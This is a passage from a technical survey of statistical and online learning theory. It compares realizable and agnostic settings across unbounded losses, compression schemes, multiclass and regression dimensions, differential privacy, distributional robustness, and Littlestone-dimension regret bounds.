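Φ(0) is the smallest number of errors on the real sample. At β = 1/2 the labels are coin tosses, so Φ(1/2) is at least n/2 − C√(dn). The learner therefore makes at most C√(dn) more mistakes than the best hypothesis. Averaging over prefixes and choosing a cut-off on fresh examples, as Mathiasen and colleagues do, turns this into a guarantee that holds with high probability.

The method is impractical as stated because it goes through every pattern of flipped labels. The bound also does not improve when the best possible risk is small, unlike the 2021 learner's bound, which does but contains the extra logarithms.

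### When errors have no upper limit

Now suppose every hypothesis is defined everywhere, but labels and predictions are whole numbers and the error is |h(x) − y|. The risk is the expected error, which can be infinite. A wrong prediction is off by at least 1, so the probability of a wrong prediction is at most the risk, and L* = 0 still implies realizable samples. But a small probability of being wrong no longer implies a small risk.

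Tsir Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with functions on the positive integers that are non-zero at only finitely many of them. Let the true label of k be g(k) = k, and let P(k) > 0 be the probability that x = k. Every sample is realizable, because some function in the class agrees with g up to the largest instance in the sample and is 0 afterwards. If h_N agrees with g up to N and is 0 from there on, its risk is

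(N + 1)·P(N + 1) + (N + 2)·P(N + 2) + …

When the full sum of k·P(k) is finite, these tails tend to 0, so L* = 0. No function in the class attains it, since g is non-zero everywhere. When the full sum is infinite, every function in the class has infinite risk, because each is 0 from some point on.

If P(k) is proportional to 1/k³, the distribution is realizable but not strictly realizable, and h_N has risk of about 0.83/N. If P(k) is proportional to 1/k², h_N is wrong with probability about 0.61/N, which also tends to 0, but its risk is infinite for every N. Realizable samples on the integers always imply L* = 0 when errors are 0 or 1, but with unbounded errors L* can be ∞ even if the samples are realizable.

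For this class, a learner can memorize the labels it has seen and output 0 elsewhere. Its risk tends to 0 whenever L* = 0, whether or not any function attains the infimum. This is because every integer with positive probability eventually appears, and the unseen integers' contribution to the risk tends to 0.

### A realizable problem that defeats every learner

For some classes, even strict realizability is not enough. Tsir Cohen and colleagues draw x uniformly from (0, 1) and divide this interval into pieces I₁, I₂, …, where I_k runs from 2⁻ᵏ to 2^−(k−1) and has length 2⁻ᵏ. For each piece, a fair coin toss decides whether every point in I_k is labeled 0 or 2^(2k+1). The class contains a function for every possible sequence of tosses, so some function in it always has risk 0.

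After n examples, infinitely many pieces remain unseen, and the sample contains no information about their coins. At every point of an unseen piece I_k, the distances from the learner's prediction to the two possible labels add up to at least 2^(2k+1). Multiplying by the length of the piece gives 2^(k+1), so at least one of the two coin outcomes contributes 2^k or more to the risk. The coin produces such an outcome with probability at least 1/2. Since the coins are independent, this happens on infinitely many unseen pieces with probability 1, so the risk is infinite.

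The argument averages over the coins, but it implies that for each learner, some fixed outcome of the coins gives infinite risk at every sample size, with probability 1. A learner that memorizes the label of each piece is still rarely wrong, because after 1,000 examples the unseen pieces have a total length of about 0.0014 on average. Tsir Cohen and Kontorovich asked in 2022 whether a finite Bayes risk was enough for learning with unbounded errors. The Bayes risk in this example is 0, so a finite Bayes risk is not enough.

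The same argument shows how much the definition of realizability matters for functions that are non-zero at finitely many integers. Let P(k) be proportional to 1/k², and choose each g(k) to be 0 or k by a coin toss. Every sample is realizable, but each unseen k adds at least a constant times 1/k to the risk with probability 1/2, and these contributions sum to infinity. So no learner can succeed on every distribution with realizable samples, although the memorizing learner succeeds on every distribution with L* = 0.

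### Trees with growing gaps

The obstacle in the interval example generalizes to an infinite binary tree with an instance at each node and a label on each of the two branches below it. Every finite path agrees with some hypothesis, and the two labels below a node at depth k are at least γ_k apart, where γ_k grows without limit. Tsir Cohen and colleagues prove that a class has no such tree if and only if some learner's risk tends to 0 with probability 1 under every realizable distribution. Their theorem assumes the compact, continuous parameters described earlier for infinite sequences, which make L* = 0 equivalent to strict realizability.

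If there is a tree, coin tosses choose a path through it. For each m = 1, 2, 3, …, the distribution gives probability 6/(π²m²) to a node on the path where the labels are at least m² apart. At each unseen node, the learner is off by at least m²/2 with probability at least 1/2, and an error that large adds at least 3/π² ≈ 0.3 to the risk. Such errors occur at infinitely many nodes, so the risk is infinite.

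If there is no tree, the learner uses half its sample to play a game in which an opponent proposes an instance and two labels that are far apart. The opponent eventually has no legal move, which limits the plausible labels of each instance to a bounded range. The learner then divides the instances into countably many groups and applies an existing method for bounded errors to each group.

Functions on [0, 1] whose slope is at most L have no such tree, although their values can be arbitrarily large, because once one label is known, all the other values lie within L of it. On the whole real line the class has such a tree, because instances can be far enough apart for their values to differ by any amount.

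Without compactness, a tree does not always prevent learning. The earlier class built from binary digits has a tree, but the memorizing learner succeeds on it. Tsir Cohen and colleagues also list the non-decreasing functions on [0, 1] as a class with a tree. But a function that fits a path whose labels grow without limit would need an infinite value at 1, so no single function in the class fits the whole path and the lower bound does not apply. A learner for this class can copy the label of the nearest example to the left.

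The agnostic version of the problem remains open. Every move in the learner's game must agree with some hypothesis, but labels in agnostic data need not.

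## If a class can be learned from realizable data, can it be learned agnostically?

In binary classification, any class that can be learned from realizable data can also be learned agnostically, because a class is learnable in either setting exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The classical proof is indirect, in that it uses only the existence of a realizable learner, without running it. If such a learner exists, the class has finite VC dimension and therefore uniform convergence, so ERM meets the agnostic goal.

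This argument fails for classes that are learnable without uniform convergence. Hopkins and colleagues give an example from Benedek and Itai in which the learner knows in advance that x is uniform on [0, 1]. The class consists of the earlier finite-subset rules on [0, 1] and the constant 1. One realizable example is enough, because the learner can output the constant that matches the example's label. Every finite-subset rule equals the constant 0 except on a set of probability zero, so the output has zero risk with probability 1.

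ERM fails here on agnostic data. Suppose each label is 1 with probability 0.9, regardless of x. The instances in the sample are all different, so the rule that outputs 1 on those labelled 1 and 0 everywhere else makes no errors on the sample. Once both labels have appeared, ERM returns a rule of this kind. Its risk is 0.9, while the constant rule 1 has risk 0.1.

### Turning a realizable learner into an agnostic one

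Hopkins and colleagues found a direct way to convert any realizable learner into an agnostic one. Let A be a learner that achieves accuracy ε/2 with confidence parameter δ/2 from n₀ realizable examples.

1. Draw n₀ instances without their labels.
2. Run A on these instances once for every labelling that the class can give them, and collect the outputs in a set C.
3. Draw fresh labelled examples and return the member of C that makes the fewest errors on them.

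In the example on [0, 1], n₀ is 1. The class can label a single instance 0 or 1, so C contains the two constants. Step 3 picks the one that matches the more common label. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 877 labelled examples are enough.

To see why C contains a nearly best rule, let h* be the hypothesis with the smallest risk. (If none attains L*, a hypothesis with risk arbitrarily close to L* will do.) The real labels may disagree with h*, but step 2 does not use them. One of the labellings it tries is the one that h* gives. On that labelling, A receives n₀ realizable examples with target h*, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2 it outputs a rule g that disagrees with h* on at most a fraction ε/2 of instances. The risks of two rules differ by at most the probability that they disagree, so

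er(g) ≤ er(h*) + P[g(x) ≠ h*(x)] ≤ L* + ε/2.

The learner does not know which member of C is g, but step 3 only has to find one that is about as good.

The proof relies on P determining h* before the learner draws any instances. For any hypothesis fixed in advance, C is likely to contain a close approximation, but it may miss other hypotheses. Hopkins and colleagues call such a random set a *non-uniform cover*. They also show that building a set that approximates every hypothesis at once can take more examples.

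### How many examples the conversion uses

Step 3 is ERM over a finite class. If the class can label the n₀ instances in N ways, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that

8 ln(4N/δ)/ε²

labelled examples are enough to come within ε/2 of the best rule in C, with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Since N is at most 2 to the power n₀, the number of labelled examples is at most of order (n₀ + log(1/δ))/ε². For a class of VC dimension d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a much smaller N, and the number is of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε². This exceeds the best possible order only by the factor log(1/ε).

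For integer thresholds, suppose A returns the threshold at the largest instance with label 1. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, A needs 736 instances to achieve accuracy 0.005 with confidence parameter 0.025. Thresholds can label these instances in at most 737 ways, so step 3 needs about 879,000 labelled examples. With the bound of 2⁷³⁶ labellings instead, it would need about 41 million.

The conversion leaves the distribution of x unchanged, so it turns a learner that works only for certain distributions of x into an agnostic learner for those same distributions. The classical approach cannot prove this in general, because it needs a dimension that characterizes learnability. Lechner and Ben-David showed that no finite characterization of learnability exists for arbitrary families of distributions.

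The main drawback is computing time, since step 2 runs A once for every labelling. A fast conversion for proper learners would imply P = NP, because halfspaces are easy to fit to realizable data but agnostic proper learning of them is NP-hard. For partial concept classes, h* may be undefined on some of the instances drawn, so Hopkins and colleagues run A on every labelling of every subset.

### The route through compression

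In *On statistical learning via the lens of compression*, David, Moran and Yehudayoff (2016) had already connected the two settings in another way. A *sample compression scheme* keeps a few examples from a realizable sample, possibly with some extra bits, and uses them to reconstruct a rule that fits the whole sample. For integer thresholds, the scheme needs to keep only the largest instance with label 1, and it places the threshold there.

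The first step is to turn a realizable learner into a compression scheme. Suppose the learner needs d₀ examples to achieve error 1/3 with probability 2/3. For any weighting of the m examples in a realizable sample, some d₀ of them must lead the learner to a rule with weighted error at most 1/3. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is a probability distribution over rules learned from d₀ of the examples under which each of the m examples gets its correct label with probability at least 2/3. A majority vote of about log m rules drawn from this distribution can fit the whole sample. The scheme can reconstruct the vote from the examples that trained those rules, about d₀ log m in all, and some bits that record which examples trained which rule.

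The next step extends the scheme to samples that no hypothesis fits. The extended scheme chooses a hypothesis h* with the fewest errors on the sample and compresses only the examples that h* labels correctly. The reconstructed rule labels all of those examples correctly, and h* is wrong on the rest, so the rule makes no more errors than h*. For example, in the sample (2, 1), (5, 0), (7, 1), (9, 0), h₇ misclassifies only the instance 5. The other three examples compress to (7, 1), from which the scheme reconstructs h₇.

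Finally, compression prevents overfitting. If we fix the positions of the k kept items in the sample, the reconstructed rule is independent of the remaining examples, so its error rate on them is a fair estimate of its risk. A union bound over the possible positions shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most

L* + 100·√((k log(m/k) + k + log(1/δ))/m).

Since k grows only slightly faster than log m, the excess risk tends to zero. The argument works even with infinitely many labels, when uniform convergence can fail for learnable classes and the set C of Hopkins and colleagues may be infinite.

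For binary classes, the size of the compressed sample need not grow with m. Moran and Yehudayoff proved this in 2016 with a bound exponential in the VC dimension d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduced the bound to order d² log² d, which also holds for agnostic samples. An AI system running on Gemini 4 Carbon found the result autonomously. Floyd and Warmuth's conjecture that order d is enough remains open. Learning binary classes through compression still takes more examples than ERM, since the d² log² d bound gives an agnostic sample size of about d²/ε² and ERM needs only about d/ε².

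### Many labels and two dimensions

With more than two labels, the same classes are learnable in both settings, but different properties of the class can determine how many examples each setting needs.

A class *Natarajan-shatters* a set of instances if there are two labellings f and g that differ on every instance in the set, and the class produces every labelling that takes each instance's label from either f or g. The *Natarajan dimension*, Nat, is the size of the largest such set. The *Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension*, DS, is the size of the largest set on which the class meets a weaker requirement. It must produce a finite, non-empty collection of labellings in which every labelling has, for each instance, another in the collection that differs from it only on that instance. With two labels, both dimensions equal the VC dimension. With unlimited labels, Nat can be 1 while DS is infinite,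 and a class is learnable exactly when DS is finite.

In the realizable setting, the number of examples is between DS/ε and about DS^1.5/ε, up to logarithmic factors. It was natural to expect an agnostic bound of about DS/ε². Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, proved instead that the agnostic number is, up to logarithmic factors,

(Nat + log(1/δ))/ε² + R/ε,

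where R is the number of examples needed to achieve some fixed error below 1/2 on realizable data. R is at least of order DS and at most about DS^1.5, so the agnostic number is at most about

(Nat + log(1/δ))/ε² + DS^1.5/ε.

The Natarajan dimension therefore matters most when ε is small, although it does not determine which classes are learnable. The table shows the two terms for Nat = 1 and R = 1,000, omitting constants, logarithms and the δ term.

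| ε | R/ε | Nat/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

At ε = 0.01, agnostic learning costs little more than realizable learning, because the 1/ε² term is only a tenth of the other.

The algorithm of Cohen and colleagues separates the two parts of the sample size by first reducing the number of labels it has to consider. It turns a realizable learner into a compression scheme and reconstructs a rule from every small set of examples. These rules form a finite collection F. One of the sets compresses the examples that h* labels correctly, so F contains a rule f* that is nearly always right when h* is.

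The algorithm then builds a list of rules from F, one at a time. On each new example, a rule scores a point if it labels the example correctly and every rule already on the list is wrong. The algorithm gives more weight to the rules that score. An example can have only one first correct rule on the list, so the rules chosen for the list score at most 1 point in total, on average. A standard guarantee for this kind of weighting then limits the total that any rule in F could have scored to 2 + 4 ln|F|. A rule's average score per round falls as the list grows, so after T rounds it is at most (2 + 4 ln|F|)/T. A list of length about ln|F|/ε therefore includes nearly all of f*'s correct predictions, and building it takes about R/ε examples.

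In the last stage, the learner finds a rule that picks one label from the list for each instance. It treats a hypothesis as undefined wherever its label is not on the list, so the theory of partial concept classes applies. Because the list is short, about Nat/ε² examples are enough.

It would not be enough for the list to usually contain the correct label. Suppose the class consists of the constants 0, 1, …, K, and the label is 0 with probability 1/3 and otherwise uniform on 1, …, K. The list 1, …, K contains the correct label two thirds of the time, but when K is large, any one label on it is almost always wrong. The constant 0, which is not on the list, is right a third of the time.

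### When some errors cost more than others

The compression argument relies on all errors having the same loss. The reconstructed rule can then do no worse than h* on the examples that h* mislabels. If losses can differ between errors, the reconstructed rule may incur a larger loss than h* on those examples. David and colleagues proved that the equivalence can fail even when the loss takes only three values.

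Hopkins and colleagues give a simpler example in which every label is a pair of bits. The loss is 0 if the first bits of the prediction and the label agree, 1 if only the first bits differ, and a large number, say 100, if both bits differ. The class contains all functions whose output always has first bit 0. On realizable data, the first bit of every label is 0, so every hypothesis in the class has zero risk and a learner can output any of them.

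Now draw x uniformly from 2n instances and fix both bits of each instance's label by fair coin tosses. The hypothesis with the correct second bits has risk at most 1. But at least half of the instances are unseen by a learner with n examples, and on each of these its prediction gets both bits wrong with probability 1/4. Its expected risk is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/4 × 100 = 12.5. Being able to learn realizable data doesn't help the learner predict the second bit, because that bit was irrelevant on such data.

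This cannot happen with a finite set of labels if every wrong label has a positive loss. In that case, the conversion of Hopkins and colleagues still works, but A has to be more accurate by a factor that depends on the ratio of the largest loss to the smallest positive loss.

### When one clean example identifies the target

With real-valued labels, the equivalence can fail even for the ordinary absolute error |h(x) − y|. Hopkins and colleagues start from the rules f that output 1 on only finitely many positive integers. They give each f a code,

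s(f) = f(1)/2 + f(2)/4 + f(3)/8 + …,

and define the hypothesis h_f(x) = f(x) + s(f). If f outputs 1 only on 1 and 3, its code is 0.625, so h_f outputs 1.625 on 1 and 3 and 0.625 on every other integer.

Each rule f has its own code, which is less than 1, so the fractional part of any value of h_f is that code and determines f. Any two hypotheses therefore differ at every input, and one clean example identifies the target. Given (2, 0.625), for instance, the learner writes 0.625 in binary as 0.101 and recovers f.

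A tiny error in the labels can destroy the code. Suppose x is drawn uniformly from the 2n integers 21, …, 20 + 2n, and a fair coin toss for each integer fixes its label as exactly 0 or 1. Some rule f in the original class matches all these labels and outputs 0 everywhere else. Its code is less than 2⁻²⁰, so h_f is off by less than one millionth on every example, and L* is also below one millionth. But the labels no longer contain the code, and at least half of the integers are missing from a sample of n examples. The learner's expected error on each missing integer is at least 1/2, so its expected risk is at least 1/4 for every n.

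The conversion fails here because even a single instance has infinitely many possible labels, one for each code, so C is infinite. Hopkins and colleagues show that such hidden codes are essentially the only obstacle. For a bounded loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, a class is agnostically learnable exactly when suitably rounded versions of it are learnable from realizable data.

### Different dimensions for regression

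In regression, the learner predicts real-valued labels. Agnostic learnability then depends on the *fat-shattering dimension*. A class γ-fat-shatters a set of instances if each instance has a reference value such that, for every pattern of "above" and "below", some hypothesis is at least γ above or below the reference values in that pattern. The dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest such set. A class with values in [0, 1] is agnostically learnable exactly when this dimension is finite for every γ > 0. Anderson and Benedikt (2025), in *From learnable objects to learnable random objects*, quote a sample bound of order

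(F log²(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where F is the fat-shattering dimension at scale ε/9.

The class with codes has infinite fat-shattering dimension, because its hypotheses can take any pattern of values near 0 and 1 on any number of large integers. Halving all the values puts them in [0, 1] and leaves the dimension infinite. *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression* (Attias, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar class, which goes back to Bartlett, Long and Williamson, to separate realizable from agnostic learning. Finite fat-shattering dimension is sufficient but not necessary for realizable learning.

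Attias and colleagues characterize the realizable case with a dimension based on the one-inclusion graph, where an edge now joins all the labellings that agree on every instance except one. At scale γ, the dimension is the largest number of instances for which, however we direct the edges, some labelling has errors above γ on more than a fixed fraction of the instances. In the class with codes, any two hypotheses differ everywhere, so the graph on two or more instances has no edges between different labellings and the learner never has to choose between labels.

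They also found that in realizable regression, some classes are learnable but not by every ERM learner, while others are learnable by every ERM learner even though they lack uniform convergence.

Anderson and Benedikt found another difference between the two settings when they replaced hypotheses with averages over randomly chosen hypotheses. If the original class is agnostically learnable, so is the class of averages, but realizable learnability is not always preserved.

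### Adding privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one example can influence a learner's output. With privacy parameter τ, replacing one example changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^τ, apart from a small additive allowance. A smaller τ means stricter privacy.

A class that can be learned from realizable data without privacy may not be privately learnable, because private learning requires finite Littlestone dimension. The integer thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, so no private learner exists for them in either the realizable or the agnostic setting. The remaining question is whether we can convert a private realizable learner into a private agnostic one.

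The conversion of Hopkins and colleagues does not achieve this, even with a private method in step 3, because the set C can reveal the instances from step 1. With thresholds, for example, nearly every rule in C has its threshold at one of those instances. The conversion is therefore only *semi-private*, meaning that the unlabelled instances must be public. It needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε unlabelled instances, and no semi-private method can improve the dependence on ε for classes with infinite Littlestone dimension.

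Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer took a different approach in 2015. They listed one hypothesis for each labelling that the class can give the sample's instances, then chose one at random, strongly favouring those with few errors. They relabelled the whole sample with the chosen hypothesis, which made it realizable, and ran the private realizable learner on it. This gives only a constant level of privacy. For stronger privacy, meaning a smaller τ, the standard method was to use a random fraction τ of the data and discard the rest, which raised the number of extra examples needed for agnostic learning to about d/(τε²).

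Li, Wang and Ye (2025), in *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, removed the factor 1/τ. They still relabel only a small random part T of the sample, but use the remaining part W to choose the hypothesis. Scoring a hypothesis by its errors on W would not be private. Changing one example in T can change the list, and two hypotheses that agree on the rest of T may disagree on all of W. Instead, the score of h is

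the minimum over f in H of (the fraction of T on which h and f disagree + the empirical risk of f on W).

This score depends on h only through its labels on T, so changing one example has a small effect. If the private realizable learner needs m examples, the agnostic learner needs about m + d/ε², up to constant and logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and ε = τ = 0.01, the extra term is about 100,000, compared with 10 million before. Agnostic learning needs about d/ε² examples even without privacy, so stricter privacy increases the number of examples needed only by increasing m.

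### Guarding against a change of distribution

The gap between the two settings can also shrink. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, consider learners that train on examples from P but may face a different distribution Q afterwards. The *robust risk* of a rule is its largest risk under any Q within a distance ρ of P. If t is the factor by which Q changes the probability of an example, the distance is the average over P of

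(tᵏ − kt + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)),

for a fixed order k > 1. A larger k makes extreme changes more costly.

The worst Q puts extra probability on the examples the rule gets wrong. If their total probability is p and Q multiplies it by t, the distance is of order ptᵏ when p is small and t is large. So t can be at most of order (ρ/p)^(1/k), and the robust risk pt is at most of order ρ^(1/k)·p^(1−1/k). With k = 2 and ρ = 1/2, the robust risk is p + √(p(1 − p)), so an ordinary risk of 0.0001 gives a robust risk of about 0.01.

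To bring the robust risk down to ε, the learner must therefore reduce its ordinary risk to order ε^(k/(k−1))/ρ^(1/(k−1)). On realizable data, when ε is small, this takes on the order of

ρ^(1/(k−1))·(d + log(1/δ))/ε^(k/(k−1))

examples. The agnostic exponent is the larger of 2 and k/(k − 1). The table shows how the number of examples depends on ε for a fixed ρ > 0, ignoring logarithmic factors in the agnostic column.

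| Goal | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
| Robust risk, k = 3 | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε² |
| Robust risk, k = 2 | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Robust risk, k = 1.5 | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |

Finite VC dimension is still enough for learning in both settings, and ERM still works, because a rule with lower ordinary risk never has higher robust risk. But the learner must estimate the ordinary risk more precisely. With n examples, an estimate of a risk near p is typically off by about √(p/n), and converting to robust risk multiplies this error by a factor of order p^(−1/k), giving an error of order p^(1/2−1/k)/√n. For k > 2, this error is largest when p is large, so the hardest distributions are far from realizable and the agnostic exponent stays at 2. For k < 2, it is largest when p is small, so nearly realizable distributions are the hardest and assuming L* = 0 no longer improves the exponent.

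## What does an adversarial sequence cost the learner in each setting?

A learner that guards against a change of distribution still trains on independent examples. In online learning there need not be any distribution. The examples arrive one at a time, and an adversary can choose each of them to cause as many errors as possible. Each round t has three steps:

1. The adversary shows the learner an instance xₜ.
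2. The learner predicts its label.
3. The adversary reveals the label yₜ. If the prediction was different, the learner has made a mistake.

In the realizable version, the adversary must keep every prefix of the sequence realizable, and the cost to the learner is its number of mistakes. In the agnostic version, the adversary can use any labels. If it tosses a fair coin for each one, every learner is wrong about half the time, so the number of mistakes reveals little about the learner. The cost is instead the *regret* after T rounds:

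regret = (the learner's mistakes) − (the fewest mistakes that any h in H makes on the same T examples).

Regret is the online counterpart of excess risk. The learner aims to keep regret growing more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round tends to zero. On a realizable sequence, regret equals the number of mistakes.

### Littlestone trees

A *Littlestone tree* is a binary tree with an instance at each node and two branches from it, one for the label 0 and one for the label 1. For every finite path from the top, some hypothesis in the class must give each instance the label of the branch taken. The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest depth k for which the class has a tree with k instances on every path, or infinity if it has trees of every finite depth. In bounds for online learning, d denotes this dimension instead of the VC dimension.

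For integer thresholds on the instances 1 to 7, a tree of depth 3 starts with 4. The next instance is 2 if the label of 4 is 0, and 6 if it is 1. The bottom row is 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each of the tree's eight paths fits exactly one of the thresholds h₀ to h₇.

An adversary can use a tree of depth d to force d mistakes. It presents the instance at the top, reveals the label the learner did not predict, moves down the branch for that label, and repeats. After d rounds, some hypothesis still fits all the examples.

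The Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension, because a shattered set gives a shattered tree whose nodes at each level all have the same instance. It is at most log₂|H|, because each of the 2ᵏ paths in a shattered tree of depth k needs its own hypothesis. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, used thresholds to show how much the two dimensions can differ. On the integers from 1 to 2ᵏ − 1, thresholds have VC dimension 1 and Littlestone dimension k.

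On the interval [0, 1], thresholds still have VC dimension 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite. For each c in [0, 1], let h_c output 1 when x ≤ c. The adversary can use the same binary search as for rational thresholds, presenting the midpoint of the remaining interval and contradicting the learner each time. After k rounds the interval has length 2⁻ᵏ and still contains infinitely many thresholds, so the adversary can force a mistake in every round. Random examples are much less harmful because they rarely fall close to the boundary, whereas the adversary always picks a point whose label the earlier examples don't determine.

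### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

For a finite class H, the *halving algorithm* makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. It predicts the label that most hypotheses in the version space give, so each mistake removes at least half of them.

Littlestone's *Standard Optimal Algorithm* (SOA) also keeps the version space V. Given an instance x, it splits V into V₀, the hypotheses that output 0 on x, and V₁, those that output 1. It predicts the label whose part has the larger Littlestone dimension, rather than the one whose part has more hypotheses. An empty set has dimension −1 by convention.

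SOA makes at most d mistakes on any realizable sequence:

1. Suppose V has dimension k. Then V₀ and V₁ cannot both have dimension k. If they did, one could put x at the top of a new tree, with a tree of depth k for V₀ below the label 0 and one for V₁ below the label 1. That would be a tree of depth k + 1 for V.
2. The part with the smaller dimension therefore has dimension at most k − 1. If SOA makes a mistake, this is the part that remains, so every mistake lowers the dimension of the version space by at least 1.
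3. The dimension starts at d. It never falls below 0, because the sequence is realizable and V is never empty.

Since an adversary can force d mistakes, no deterministic learner has a better guarantee.

Littlestone gives a class of nine hypotheses on which the halving algorithm can make three mistakes and SOA at most two. On one instance, five of the hypotheses output 0 and four output 1. The five differ only in which single instance they label 1, so they have dimension 1. The four produce every labelling of two other instances, so they have dimension 2. The halving algorithm predicts 0, the majority label, and if it is wrong, it can make two more mistakes on the four remaining hypotheses. SOA predicts 1 because the hypotheses that output 1 have the larger dimension, and if it is wrong, it can make at most one more mistake.

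The proof also works for partial concept classes, since it only needs hypotheses that are defined on the examples seen so far. SOA can therefore succeed even when no ordinary class could replace the partial one. *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (Cheung, Hatami and colleagues, 2023) constructs a partial class of Littlestone dimension at most 2 whose disambiguations all have infinite VC dimension.

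### Why an agnostic learner has to randomize

In the agnostic version, a deterministic learner can fail even on a class with two hypotheses. Thomas Cover observed this in 1965. Let the class contain the constants 0 and 1, and let the adversary always reveal the label the learner did not predict. After T rounds, the learner has made T mistakes. The two constants have made T mistakes between them, so the better one has made at most T/2, and the learner's regret is at least T/2.

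The usual remedy is to have the learner choose its prediction at random and to make the adversary fix the label before seeing that prediction. Fixing the label first would not help a deterministic learner, because an adversary that knows the algorithm can work out the prediction in advance. When the learner randomizes, the adversary may know the probability of each prediction but not the outcome. The learner then aims for small expected regret.

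In the realizable setting, randomization can at most halve the number of mistakes. If the adversary picks a path down a tree of depth d by tossing a fair coin at each step, every learner is wrong with probability 1/2 in each round and so makes d/2 mistakes on average.

### Following the best expert

For a finite class, the learner can use the *weighted majority* method of Littlestone and Warmuth, which treats the N hypotheses as experts and weights each by its past accuracy. Every expert starts with weight 1. The learner predicts 1 with probability equal to the share of the total weight held by experts that predict 1. After seeing the label, the learner multiplies each wrong expert's weight by e^(−η), where η > 0 is fixed.

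If the wrong experts hold a share pₜ of the weight in round t, the learner errs with probability pₜ. The update multiplies the total weight by 1 − pₜ(1 − e^(−η)), which is at most e^(−ηpₜ + η²/8). Let M be the learner's expected number of mistakes and M* the number made by the best expert. After T rounds, the total weight is at most N·e^(−ηM + η²T/8), but the best expert alone has weight e^(−ηM*). Hence

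M − M* ≤ ln(N)/η + ηT/8,

and choosing η = √(8 ln(N)/T) makes the right-hand side √(T ln(N)/2). With two constants and 10,000 rounds, the expected regret is at most 59, compared with at least 5,000 for a deterministic learner.

An infinite class has too many hypotheses to use as experts. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) solves this problem by using SOA to simulate experts, with one expert for every set of at most d of the T rounds. Each expert runs SOA, but predicts the opposite of SOA's label in the rounds in its set. It ignores the real labels and updates its version space as if its own prediction had been correct.

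For every hypothesis h, one of these experts predicts exactly as h does. If SOA ran on the same instances with labels from h, it would make at most d mistakes. The expert whose set contains exactly the rounds of those mistakes reverses each of them, so it always agrees with h. The best expert therefore does at least as well as the best hypothesis. The number of experts is

N = C(T, 0) + C(T, 1) + … + C(T, d),

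the same sum as in the Sauer–Shelah lemma, but with the Littlestone dimension in place of the VC dimension. It is at most (eT/d)ᵈ, so the regret is at most of order √(dT log(T/d)).

### The optimal regret

Ben-David and colleagues also proved that no learner can guarantee a regret below √(dT/8). Their adversary walks down a tree of depth d, presenting each instance T/d times in a row and choosing each label by a fair coin toss. It then follows the branch for the label that came up more often. Every learner makes T/2 mistakes on average. Some hypothesis agrees with the more common label in all d blocks, so it makes at most T/(2d) − √(T/(8d)) mistakes per block on average. Over d blocks, that is at least √(dT/8) fewer mistakes than the learner makes.

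The two bounds differed by a factor of about √(log T), and closing this gap was the main question the 2009 paper left open. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) removed the logarithm and showed that the optimal regret is of order √(dT).

For i.i.d. data, chaining removes the corresponding logarithm by using short lists of hypotheses that approximate the whole class. An online version would need short lists of experts that work on every sequence without seeing future instances, and they could not show that such lists exist. They used a probability distribution over experts instead. Drawing an expert means picking about d/ε of the T rounds at random and simulating SOA on those rounds only, guessing where it makes mistakes. For any hypothesis and any sequence, an expert drawn this way agrees with the hypothesis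 on all but a fraction ε of the rounds with probability at least (cε)ᵈ, for some constant c. This bound does not depend on T and is large enough for chaining to work.

The regret bound follows from an adversarial version of uniform convergence. An adversary produces a stream of items one by one and learns after each item whether a random sampler has kept it. If a class has Littlestone dimension d, a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² items is enough to estimate the frequency in the stream of every set in the class to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Such estimates are impossible for thresholds on [0, 1], because the adversary can place each new item above all the items kept so far and below all those rejected. Some threshold then outputs 1 on the whole sample but on only a small part of the stream.

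Suppose d = 10 and T = 10,000. On a realizable sequence, SOA makes at most 10 mistakes, however long the game lasts. In the agnostic version, the optimal regret is of order √(dT), which is about 316 here and doubles if the game is four times as long. The lower bound on the regret is about 112, and the method of Ben-David and colleagues guarantees at most about 620, using 2.7·10³³ simulated experts. Per round, the optimal number of mistakes falls like d/T in the realizable version and the optimal regret falls like √(d/T) in the agnostic one, a gap similar to the one between the realizable and agnostic rates for i.i.d. data.

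There are too many of these experts to use in practice, and even SOA must compute the Littlestone dimension of part of the class in every round. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) develops optimal rules that are closer to SOA, with a weighted version for agnostic data and a probabilistic version for randomized learners.

### Sequences with few errors or random noise

As with i.i.d. data, there is a range of cases between the two settings. If the best hypothesis makes at most M* mistakes, a different choice of η limits the learner's expected mistakes to

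M* + √(2M* ln N) + ln N.

For d = 10 and T = 10,000, ln N is about 77, which gives these bounds:

| Mistakes by the best hypothesis | Learner's extra mistakes, at most about |
|---|---|
| 0 | 77 |
| 10 | 116 |
| 100 | 201 |
| 1,000 | 469 |

On a realizable sequence the bound is ln N, where N is the number of experts. This comes to 77, compared with 10 for SOA. The learner must also be given M* or an upper bound on it in advance, unless it starts with a small guess and doubles that guess when necessary.

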